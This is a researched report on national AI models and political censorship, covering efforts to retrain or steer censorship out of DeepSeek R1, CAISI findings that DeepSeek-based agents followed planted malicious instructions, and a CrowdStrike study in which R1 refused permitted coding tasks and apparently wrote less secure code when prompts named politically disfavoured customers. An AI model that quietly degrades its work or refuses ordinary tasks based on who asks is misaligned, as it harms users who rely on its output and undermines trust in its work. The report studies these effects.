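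After the January dispute, the ministry raised the part of the score related to independence and practical use from 10 to 15 points, and experts checked each model against a minimum standard of independence, according to Seo's *Second-Round Results of the National Foundation Model Project* (2026). One of the benchmarks covered seven areas, including mathematics, safety and Korean, but none was specifically about political positions. Teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced in August. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry dropped the start-up Motif Technologies, even though its model scored higher on a global index than any other from outside the United States and China. Ryu attributed the decision to lower marks for usability, so independence was not the stated reason.

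### Removing DeepSeek's political limits

Other developers have kept the foreign weights and tried to remove their political bias through further training. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Perplexity had experts list about 300 censored subjects, collected questions about them, and trained R1 on factual answers. Microsoft followed in April with MAI-DS-R1, using a larger set of examples in many languages and adding general safety training.

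Both companies reported that their versions answered nearly all the questions R1 had blocked and reasoned roughly as well as before. These were the companies' own tests, but the result is plausible, since other experiments have found that models related to R1 still contain the suppressed information. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that R1's censorship is not a permanent part of the model but does not come off cleanly.

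Some of R1's censorship remained after Perplexity's training. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, the 2025 study that examined R1's skipped reasoning, also tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. At full precision it answered freely, but a compressed copy again gave refusals that matched the Party line. Compression stores each parameter with fewer digits so that a model can run on cheaper machines, and the rounding may have erased some of the small changes made by Perplexity's training. In March 2025 a developer known as xlr8harder reported that R1 1776 still refused many requests in Chinese. Testing only the full-precision model in English could miss both problems, and counting only refusals would miss any answers that still change the subject or leave out facts.

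It is less clear whether retraining added a new slant. Someone has to write or select the replacement answers, and an account of Taiwan's status acceptable to an American company may not satisfy a reader in Jakarta. There seems to be no good before-and-after test of these two models on that point.

*Refusal Steering* (2025) avoids replacement answers by adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs. Before the adjustment, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model refused to describe what young Chinese people think of their political system. Afterward, it gave an answer that the researchers considered balanced and free of anti-Chinese counter-propaganda. The researchers chose this example themselves. Cyberey and Evans's experiment on Taiwan also showed that the answer can depend on the strength of the adjustment, so this method has no obviously neutral setting either.

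### Whether political limits affect other work

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, published in November 2025 by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, gives evidence that the values carried over from a foreign model can matter even to a company that uses it only to write software. CrowdStrike's researchers ran R1's downloaded weights on 50 programming tasks, such as connecting to a database. They added irrelevant details to the system prompt about who wanted the code, in 121 combinations, and ran each task five times per combination. Another language model scored the security of each program from 1 to 5, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 91 percent of a sample of 85.

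With no added details, 19 percent of R1's programs were vulnerable. When the prompt placed the work at an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 percent, but it amounts to 8.2 percentage points, or about 20 more vulnerable programs in 250. Treating the programs as independent gives a rough measure of how surprising that is:

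0.082 / √(0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250) ≈ 2.2 standard errors

Chance alone would produce a rise this large in about two of the 120 combinations that added details. CrowdStrike states that several triggers, including Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), had statistically significant effects. That would be stronger evidence than a large rise in one combination, but CrowdStrike did not publish the calculations.

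The refusals are more convincing evidence. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. It often planned the program in detail in its reasoning, then refused in its final answer. The researchers used the model without a filter, so the refusals came from the weights. CrowdStrike found the same patterns, often stronger, in the version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, which suggests that distillation can pass them on.

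CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. On this account, R1 may have learned to associate certain names with something bad, and so behaved worse when they appeared in a prompt. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that the number of flaws also nearly doubled when a request was on behalf of the Islamic State, which most governments condemn. The effect, if real, may therefore reflect negative associations with the customer in general, with Chinese politics determining some of the names that trigger it.

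*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher using the name gersonkroiz, describes a failed attempt to repeat the finding using several approaches. In one, the judge rated 85 percent of R1's programs as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. In another, gersonkroiz used software to check 282 samples and saw no noticeable difference between two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control. A test of that size could miss an effect of 8 points. gersonkroiz also warns that CrowdStrike left out many details and that the post's writers had no security background.

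*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, July 2026) tested harmless context on a larger scale. They asked for the same kinds of program with and without a setting such as a hospital or power grid, and analysed code from six models, including R1 and Qwen3. Their software flagged 14.0 percent of the plain programs and 11.4 percent of those with a setting, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). An ordinary mention of a customer therefore doesn't seem to make code less secure. They did not try political names, so CrowdStrike's main claim remains untested at that scale. They flagged only 1.8 percent of R1's programs, compared with CrowdStrike's 19 percent and gersonkroiz's 85 percent. Rates this far apart show that the tasks and the method of judging matter more than any trigger.

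Political limits have also interrupted financial work, though rarely. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), eight models from Chinese providers answered questions about company reports, and 18 refusals remained in 23,736 attempts, or 0.08 percent. Fifteen came from three DeepSeek models, which all refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor maker whose annual report quotes Xi Jinping. Kimi K2.6, on what the paper calls its native route, refused 20 questions, six of them about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. The paper attributes the refusals to content filters, and the identical refusals from three models fit that explanation. If so, a bank running the downloaded weights on its own machines would probably avoid these refusals, but not those CrowdStrike found in R1 itself.

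## Running one model under several countries' rules

A country that builds on a foreign model adapts it for its own users, while companies such as OpenAI and Google offer one model in many countries whose governments may want different answers to the same question.

### One question about Kashmir

India's official maps show all of Kashmir as Indian. Pakistan's 2020 official map draws the Indian-held part inside Pakistan's border, with a note that its final status is undecided. If both governments required chatbots to follow their maps, a single model would have to give users in Delhi and Lahore different answers about which country Kashmir belongs to.

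| Provider's choice | User in Delhi sees | User in Lahore sees |
|---|---|---|
| One global model | India, Pakistan and China each control part of Kashmir, and their claims overlap | The same answer |
| Local versions | Kashmir is part of India | India illegally occupies part of Kashmir, and its people should vote on its future |
| Filter by location | A notice that the answer is unavailable in India | A notice that the answer is unavailable in Pakistan |
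| Withdrawal | No service | No service |

A single model is the simplest to maintain and gives both users the same facts, but its answer would break both rules. No statement about ownership fits both maps, so the model could comply everywhere only by not answering. That would also deprive a student in Brazil of an explanation that no Brazilian law forbids. Even a single model may not give everyone the same answer, since models can describe a dispute differently in Hindi and Urdu.

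Local versions let the provider comply in both countries, but they give neighbours incompatible accounts. The provider has to retest each version whenever it updates the underlying model. It also has to decide which version an Indian student in London should get.

A location filter checks where a request comes from and leaves the model unchanged. Google Maps has long done something similar by showing Kashmir's outer border as a solid line to users in India and a dotted line to users elsewhere. A company can add or remove such a filter quickly, but users can often get around it with a virtual private network, which hides their location. A crude filter might also block harmless questions, such as one about hotels in Srinagar, Kashmir's largest city.

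A provider that withdraws from a country avoids repeating a claim it considers one-sided, but people there still have questions. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China or Russia, where people can use domestic chatbots that tend to follow the government's position. A company that leaves on principle may therefore give the government more control over what people read.

### What a partner government may change

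OpenAI says its OpenAI for Countries programme, which works with governments that want their own AI, aims for ten projects in its first phase. In Estonia, it is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students that uses the local curriculum and teaching methods. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* describes a reported project with the Abu Dhabi group G42 to post-train an existing model for the Emirati dialect, culture and legal system. OpenAI has published limits on local versions.

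OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets the main rule for ChatGPT, which is that localisation may affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires an omission, ChatGPT must state in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why. It must also identify any information that OpenAI has added.

Under this policy, ChatGPT could answer the user in Delhi in formal Hindi, but it couldn't leave out Pakistan's claim merely because Indian officials preferred that. If Indian law required the omission, the user would get an incomplete answer with a notice attached. This is much better than a silent omission, because the user would know to look elsewhere.

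OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, bars localisation from overriding the binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026, so the current wording may differ. The legal exception is the weak point, because a government that can't negotiate a change can still legislate for one, and could also outlaw the notice itself. In the Emirates, where the law already punishes online material that damages the state's reputation, the exception could cover a lot of political criticism.

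Regardless of local law, OpenAI rules out helping with persecution, mass surveillance or the erosion of participation in civic processes. A law against criticising the head of state arguably erodes such participation, but OpenAI doesn't explain in the policy how it would decide. The promise about facts and the notices apply only to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. A ministry that builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's API is still bound by the prohibitions on severe harm, but citizens don't get the same guarantee that they will see what is missing.

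xAI made a local concession under more pressure. After the Philippines banned Grok, the company said it would modify the chatbot for the local market, including the "total exclusion of pornographic content", according to an AFP report in The News. The ban was about sexual images made without consent and the abuse of children, so this promise went further than the complaint.

### Why governments block foreign models

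Governments have restricted foreign chatbots on several grounds, and each calls for a different remedy.

In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data on privacy grounds. South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended in February, and the app returned in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* explains that the service raises privacy concerns because it stores prompts, replies, account information and device data on servers in China. An organisation that runs the downloaded weights on its own machines avoids this problem but keeps any political limits built into them.

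In early 2025, Australia and Taiwan barred government bodies from using DeepSeek, citing security, but left private citizens free to use it. Later American tests partly supported this concern. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. Not all Chinese models share this weakness. In July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and none of the publicly available attacks of this kind succeeded. A security ban based only on a developer's nationality would treat the two models alike.

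Three Southeast Asian countries blocked Grok in January 2026 over sexual images. Indonesia acted on 10 January and Malaysia a day later. *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026) describes them as the first countries to ban access to it. The Philippines followed on 15 January and treated the "undressing" of people in photographs as a cybercrime. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that the three governments acted on grounds of digital safety and people's rights, not morality. The way the blocks ended supports this reading. Malaysia restored access after nearly two weeks, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). Indonesia restored it on 1 February, after X committed in writing to preventing misuse, but kept the right to suspend Grok again.

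In July 2025 an Ankara court blocked some of Grok's posts on X after the chatbot had produced vulgar insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values. Many companies would want to prevent such language anyway, but the grounds were political because Turkish law gives the president special protection, with up to four years in prison for an insult. Safeguards against fake nude images would satisfy Indonesia without affecting any political answer, but a company that wanted to be safe in Turkey would have to make its model more careful about one particular politician.

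Governments can also object to a model on several grounds at once. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), American officials have cited privacy, hacking, propaganda and commercial dependence in their case against Chinese models, and by August 2026 the US government was weighing restrictions. A company has more difficulty answering a combined case because fixing one problem leaves the others.

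### How the US government scores Chinese models

The testing centre's full name is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it belongs to the standards agency NIST. Its measure of political slant is the "CCP alignment score", named after the Chinese Communist Party. Evaluators ask a model a question, compare the answer with a list of Chinese government talking points, and calculate

score = average share of the talking points that the answer agrees with

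The first published test, in September 2025, used 190 open-ended questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The headline finding was that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading official narratives as American models, though the underlying percentages were modest. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with 5 percent of the talking points in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

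| Published | Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | 5% | 12% |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 7% | about 26% |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | No score | No score |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | No score | No score |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | No score | No score |

The two sets of figures can't be used to show a rise, because CAISI added questions and talking points before the December test. In the December test, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same in Chinese as a DeepSeek model from May 2025, which was the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

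By this definition, a model that refused every question would agree with no talking points and score zero, so refusals should be reported alongside the score. An earlier American memo described a better design. Officials recorded whether Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1 engaged with each question and, if so, how closely they followed Beijing's position, according to *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The models often backed China's claims to disputed islands in the South China Sea.

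No newer scores have appeared. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on capability and cost, and the joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking. In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports while it carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause can't fully explain the lack of new scores, because the DeepSeek report had already left out political answers in May, and two more reports without them came out in July.

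Politicians from both parties have objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, pointed out that the administration's own AI plan had told the centre to study Chinese models for propaganda and censorship.

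The evaluator is part of a government that wants American models to win. When the first results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That preference doesn't make the measurements wrong, and academic studies have also found that Chinese models favour official positions. The preference shows more in the choice of what to measure, since a score based on Chinese talking points can't detect whether a model repeats the US government's.

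European assessments provide a partial check on American ones. Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported in 2026 that DeepSeek concealed key information about Estonian security and inserted Chinese propaganda, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank focused on Europe. Estonia has less commercial interest in the result than the United States does, but its intelligence service is not a neutral reviewer either.

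### What Russia and China offer abroad

Russia wants to sell other governments the kind of control it is building at home. One aim of its 2026 AI law is to promote Russian models abroad. In June, Alexander Vedyakhin of the state-controlled bank Sber told Reuters that its main targets were countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that could not afford to develop their own AI. He conceded the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones, but said they would be cheaper and easier to adapt.

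The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) examines what a buyer would control. The law doesn't specify whether a foreign government would get a copy of the model to run and modify, or only access to a service in Russia. If it only had access to the service, the provider could change the filters or suspend the service, and the buyer's data could be subject to Russian surveillance laws. The buyer might also request censorship itself, for example by having the system label protests as security threats.

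The offer also has a practical weakness, because Russia itself depends on foreign technology. Sber has been looking for Chinese chips to run its GigaChat model. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* reports that T-Bank, a large private bank, built its models on Alibaba's Qwen and estimates that this saved up to 90 percent of the cost of training from scratch. A government that bought a system like this would depend on two foreign countries instead of one. The offer is still mainly a sales pitch, since the Atlantic Council names no government that has bought such a system so far.

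China's approach has spread widely because most Chinese developers publish their weights and charge little for their services. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face by March 2026. Wide use brings improvements, which attract more users. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that state support has played a substantial part in this spread but doesn't fully explain it. That support may not last.

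American legislators see a more deliberate plan. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated how American companies use Chinese models. Their joint report notes that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a Chinese state academy described a strategy of using cheap exports to bind users to Chinese technology. The committees argue that the second stage of this strategy has begun, citing new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements and reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

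The committees have an interest in making the threat sound serious, and their main recommendation is to build an American alternative. The change in licences is still a concern for adopters, because a ministry that has downloaded one version may not get the next on the same terms. In terms of values, downloaded weights are a safer choice than a Russian-hosted service, because their political limits stay fixed and the adopter can study them.

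### Checks before deployment

An adopter should first find out which base model a product uses. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* warns that Europeans could encounter Chinese government narratives in a chatbot without knowing it was built on a Chinese model. It also found that developers struggled to remove this influence. But in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) reports that a model trained on a DeepSeek model's answers acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs that the original had denied. Because derivatives vary this much, the adopter has to test the finished product rather than rely on the base model's scores.

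The questions should cover the adopter's own disputes as well as the usual Chinese topics. Estonia's intelligence service asked about Estonian security and found problems that a standard question bank would probably miss. An Indian ministry would include questions about Kashmir, and a Philippine ministry would include questions about the South China Sea.

Adopters need to ask the model each question in every language their users will write in, because they can't know in advance whether a given model's answers will vary by language. Kimi K2 Thinking's scores differed by a factor of almost four between English and Chinese. By contrast, *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with over 100 prompts and found almost identical answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin.

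Paired prompts, which change only the country, help separate political limits from general caution, as they did in the experiment with lawful political requests. A simple calculation shows whether a difference is likely to be real. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model fails to help only when the prompt names the sensitive country, and c the number in which it fails only for the other country. Then

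z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be chance. With 100 pairs, 15 failures of the first kind and 5 of the second give 10/√20, or about 2.2. At least one comparison country should be a place where the same activity is also risky, or else concern for the user's safety could look like loyalty to a government.

Reviewers who speak the language should sort the responses into full answers, refusals, deflections and repetitions of an official position, because counting only refusals would miss much of how DeepSeek's models changed. When China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, asked sensitive questions in Chinese, V3 gave complete answers 52 percent of the time and the original R1 only 30 percent. A later version of R1 gave more stock replies that read like official statements.

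Finally, the adopter should put the same questions to the hosted service and to the downloaded weights. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American centre CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and warned that the developer's API might give different results. If both versions withhold the same facts, the adopter needs more training or another model. If only the hosted service withholds them, running the weights locally may solve the problem. The local test should use the same compressed version that users will get, because compression can bring back refusals that retraining had removed. Unlike a downloaded copy, a hosted service can be changed by its provider at any time, so the adopter has to retest it regularly from every country where it has users.

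## What national models mean for shared alignment norms

Researchers define "alignment" as making an AI system follow human intentions and values, without specifying whose. By that definition, a Chinese company aligns its chatbot when it trains it to pass the regulator's tests, and Swiss researchers aligned Apertus when they trained it on their charter. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), there is no single set of human values for developers to find, because different people and institutions hold values that partly overlap and sometimes conflict.

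*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives safely, from legitimacy, which concerns who has the right to set those objectives and whether the people who live under the system accept that authority. Acceptance is hard to observe in a country that imprisons critics, because people there may keep quiet without agreeing.

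Developers usually choose a model's values today, since they write or select the training examples. Users could choose through settings, but some would choose a model that helps them harm other people. Citizens could decide together, though developers have rarely tried this beyond a small survey. A government can impose its choice on everyone, so its claim to decide needs the closest examination.

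### The case for state authority

The case for national models begins with self-determination. The two main UN human rights treaties both open by recognising the right of all peoples to pursue their own cultural development. Governments already decide what state schools teach about history, and a chatbot that millions of pupils consult also influences what they learn about it.

Governments can also be more accountable than companies. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, describe how Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" Grok answers he disagreed with. Grok's tone soon changed, apparently because xAI had edited its system prompt, and it praised Hitler after some of these edits, in which no electorate had any say.

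Most countries have little influence over such companies. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that advanced chips and AI capabilities are concentrated in the United States and China, which leaves many other countries dependent on technology they neither develop nor fully control. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues in *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) that "State governance should not be replaced by private sector governance."

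These arguments work fairly well in India. Voters can remove the government, and a court has struck down its attempt to have officials label online claims about the government as false. If parliament passed a law on how chatbots should describe caste, opponents could campaign against it and sue. A majority could still use such a law against a minority, so elections alone are not enough.

The argument from accountability fails in Vietnam, because the Communist Party permits no rival and the state imprisons people for posting criticism. The other arguments are partly right. Vietnamese people have a language and a history that no American company has a mandate to interpret. But self-determination belongs to peoples, and Vietnamese voters can't replace the Party that claims to exercise it for them. Just Security quotes a member of the Party's Politburo who described AI investment as affirming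 the country's "historical sovereignty". Distrust of foreign companies doesn't justify the government's claim either, because their lack of authority doesn't give the government any.

### The case against

A government that sets the rules for how chatbots describe it has a conflict of interest. In Vietnam, such rules are also hard to challenge, because they withhold the information people would need to object to them.

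The same conflict exists in democracies, where it usually does less damage. An Indian minister objected to Gemini's answer about his prime minister, and the only example of dogma in an American executive order was the ideas of the administration's opponents. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) studies authoritarian practices instead of types of regime because democracies can adopt such practices too. Indian and American voters can reverse a bad rule, but only if they learn that it exists.

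Defenders of state authority can reply that this objection would also rule out acceptable government uses. A tax office's chatbot, for example, has to follow the tax code, and nobody considers that censorship. *Positive Alignment* (2026) criticises central control of values, with China as its main example, but accepts that government specifications can make sense for certain public uses. It warns that any institution becomes a chokepoint if it builds one set of values into a model before others adapt it. That warning would apply to a large company as well as a ministry.

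The reply is right about public services, but it justifies only limited authority. A state has a good claim to control its own chatbot's answers about tax rates, but that gives it little basis for controlling every chatbot's answers about the finance minister.

### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Some researchers want to avoid choosing one set of values by building models that can represent many values and perspectives, an approach called pluralistic alignment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of it, each of which would treat an official position differently.

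Suppose a user asks whether Thailand should change its law against insulting the monarchy, which carries 3 to 15 years in prison. The party that won the most seats in the 2023 election had promised to amend it. In 2024 the Constitutional Court ruled that this campaign was an attempt to overthrow the constitutional monarchy, and later dissolved the party.

An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public considers acceptable at a given time. For a question x, the model's response M(x) should cover

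W(x) = {all reasonable answers y to x}

An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. The Thai user would read that defenders of the law want to protect an institution that stands above politics, and that reformers consider the sentences too harsh. The model would include the official position, but it would also have to include other reasonable answers.

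A government could still control the result by deciding which views count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues allow "top-down restrictions", such as safety rules, and Thai officials could cite the court's ruling to exclude reform as unreasonable. Sorensen and colleagues also suggest requiring a minimum level of public support, which would be harder to manipulate. The reform party won about 38 percent of the party-list vote, although not all its voters wanted to change this law.

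The Overton window applies only to questions without an established answer. The Chinese army's killing of protesters in 1989 is a documented fact, so a denial does not belong in the window. Technology is not the main obstacle to presenting a range of views. An earlier system needed several models representing different communities and another to summarise their views, while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present the range directly.

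A steerable model answers from a chosen perspective, such as a political philosophy or a culture, and should reflect it faithfully. A Thai student could ask for a royalist's view and then for a reformer's. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes this as user sovereignty, but that is true only if the user chooses the perspective. If a ministry fixes it in the system prompt, the same technique produces a model with one official view. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists adapting models to particular cultures as a popular use of steering, so many national models already rely on it. Someone also has to decide which perspectives are available. A developer may want to exclude racial hatred, and a government could exclude republicanism in the same way.

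In the distributional form, a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would:

P(model answers y to x) = share of the population that answers y

If 60 percent of Thais wanted to keep the law, the model would argue for keeping it in about 60 percent of conversations. An official position would appear in proportion to its public support. This is useful to a researcher simulating a survey but less useful to a citizen, who would see one answer and not learn how many people disagree. Sorensen and colleagues also found evidence that standard post-training can move models further from the spread of opinion in a population.

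The distributional form is least reliable in an autocracy, where people may hide their opinions. In experiments published in 2024, the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick asked Chinese citizens directly whether they supported the Communist Party, and more than 90 percent said yes. Other participants received a list of statements and reported only how many they agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones. This method produced estimates of support between 50 and 70 percent. A model trained to match the direct answers would overstate the Party's support by at least 20 points.

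All three forms need a limit on which views a model will represent. Some researchers propose that everyone affected should negotiate that limit. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that if the negotiators hold unacceptable values, the procedure may endorse those values, and argues for minimum standards that every agreement must meet. This problem is serious for negotiations between governments, because some of them imprison their critics.

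### The censor's toolkit

In a position paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment research helps censors. They call its methods dual-use, like nuclear physics, because a technique that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. They rank pretraining filters as the most expensive method with the deepest effect, and system prompts as the cheapest and shallowest.

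Most of the cited evidence concerns China. According to one report, China's regulator had companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, and another 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models had to refuse. About half of the refusal prompts concerned political ideology and criticism of the Party. These numbers are far above the minimums of 2,000 and 500 in the later national standard, so officials may have asked for more than the published rules require.

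All alignment changes a model's output, so Ball and Hackemann need a way to identify misuse. They count alignment as misuse when it violates internationally recognised human rights, or when it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge those actors' decisions.

The researchers want developers to release their alignment policies and data, at least to independent auditors. Laws can't force this on a hostile state or a company outside their reach, so the researchers also want standard tests that work without the developer's help and cover politics worldwide. They call for many competing models because they think no single one will ever be neutral. They also want schools to teach people how to recognise manipulation, and researchers to discuss possible misuse in their papers.

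*AuAu* (2026) is an early attempt at one such test. It measures authoritarian leanings with statements such as "Our society does NOT need tougher government and stricter laws." The questionnaire also includes statements in favour of traditional values. A model could agree with those because it reflects a religious community's views, without omitting any information about a government, so a high score alone would not indicate censorship.

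Competition helps least where censorship is worst. A user in China can't switch to ChatGPT without getting around a block. Open-weight models are harder to block, but few people have the equipment to run a good one.

Ball and Hackemann also oppose halting alignment research, because badly aligned models have already been linked to suicides and can help criminals. Some libertarians might want a halt, since nobody expects Microsoft to check what people write in Word. They might also see jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) as a safeguard for freedom.

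Other critics might say the danger is exaggerated, because a government can ban a model and courts in democracies restrain abuse. The researchers reply that this protection depends on strong courts and on officials who can enforce the law against foreign models. Another response is that a slanted answer can mislead people without their knowledge, whereas they notice a ban.

The toolkit can also help undo censorship, as when Perplexity used post-training to remove most of DeepSeek's political limits. But that worked because developers can still train such limits away. If safety researchers found a way to make safeguards permanent, a censor could use it to keep developers from removing a stock answer about Taiwan.

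### One refusal rule under human rights law

The human rights standard is easier to assess when applied to a particular rule. Suppose the agency behind Pathumma, a Thai state-built model, trained it to refuse every request to criticise the king. Thailand joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1996, and Article 19 protects the freedom to seek and receive information as well as to speak. It permits restrictions only if they meet several conditions.

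- **Legality.** A law must provide for the restriction, clearly enough for people to know what it covers. The Thai law against insulting the monarchy is public, but it doesn't mention chatbots. Users can't read a rule that exists only in a model's weights, so the refusal rule probably fails.
- **Legitimate aim.** The treaty lists the acceptable aims, which include protecting other people's reputations, national security and public order. The government could plausibly cite the king's reputation. It could not cite a wish to prevent debate about the monarchy, because the UN committee that monitors the treaty considers even heads of state open to criticism.
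- **Necessity and proportion.** The restriction must be the least intrusive one that works, and its benefit must justify the harm. The agency could train the model to decline only threats and invented accusations. A blanket refusal would also stop a student from getting a summary of the case for reform, so it fails.

The agency might reply that a refusal is much milder than prison and that the student can look elsewhere. That is a fair point while other chatbots are available, but it would be much weaker if the government blocked them. The agency might also want to protect users from prosecution, but a warning about the law would do that without withholding the answer.

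The treaty binds states, so it would cover a rule that Thailand wrote or required. It doesn't directly bind Google, whose Gemini refused to criticise the Thai king in the Oversight Board's tests. Under UN principles from 2011, companies should respect human rights too, but the principles are not binding.

A more fundamental objection is that many governments don't accept this standard. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not joined. Ball and Hackemann point instead to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which nearly all states have formally committed to. But the declaration is not a treaty, and it allows limits on rights to protect morality and public order, which a government can interpret broadly.

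Democracies also disagree about how to apply the standard. In 1996 the UN committee upheld a French conviction for Holocaust denial. In 2011 it stated that laws against opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the treaty, but France still punishes Holocaust denial. These disputes concern hard cases. The standard still clearly rules out a blanket ban on criticising a ruler, though a government that rejects the treaty has no obligation to accept that conclusion.

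### What governments have agreed

The disagreement over human rights was visible at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by three international lawyers, compares the statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, which represents most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom.

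The lawyers conclude that the issue divides countries, but a government may leave human rights out of a statement without opposing them. Japan, a democracy that has ratified the treaty, didn't mention them in its statement either. Uruguay's delegation delivered the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), but Uruguay included human rights law in its own statement. The group's omission may therefore reflect what over 130 governments could agree on rather than what each believes.

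The meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, but no binding rules. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where agreement is emerging: AI's promise and its wider effects, unequal access to the technology, human rights, and the need for cooperation. The summary says that protecting human rights "must be considered" throughout a system's life. A government could accept this wording and still require its chatbots to refuse to criticize the state.

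Access was the easier subject. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that in consultations before the meeting, governments ranked building technical capacity first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, the last meeting covered by its current mandate.

The United States was the only country to object when the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. "We totally reject global governance of AI," White House adviser Michael Kratsios said at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, as reported in AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States and China both endorsed the summit's final declaration, which relied on voluntary measures. Kratsios also argued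 that AI governance should stay local and serve national interests, and he urged countries to build sovereign AI on American technology, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026).

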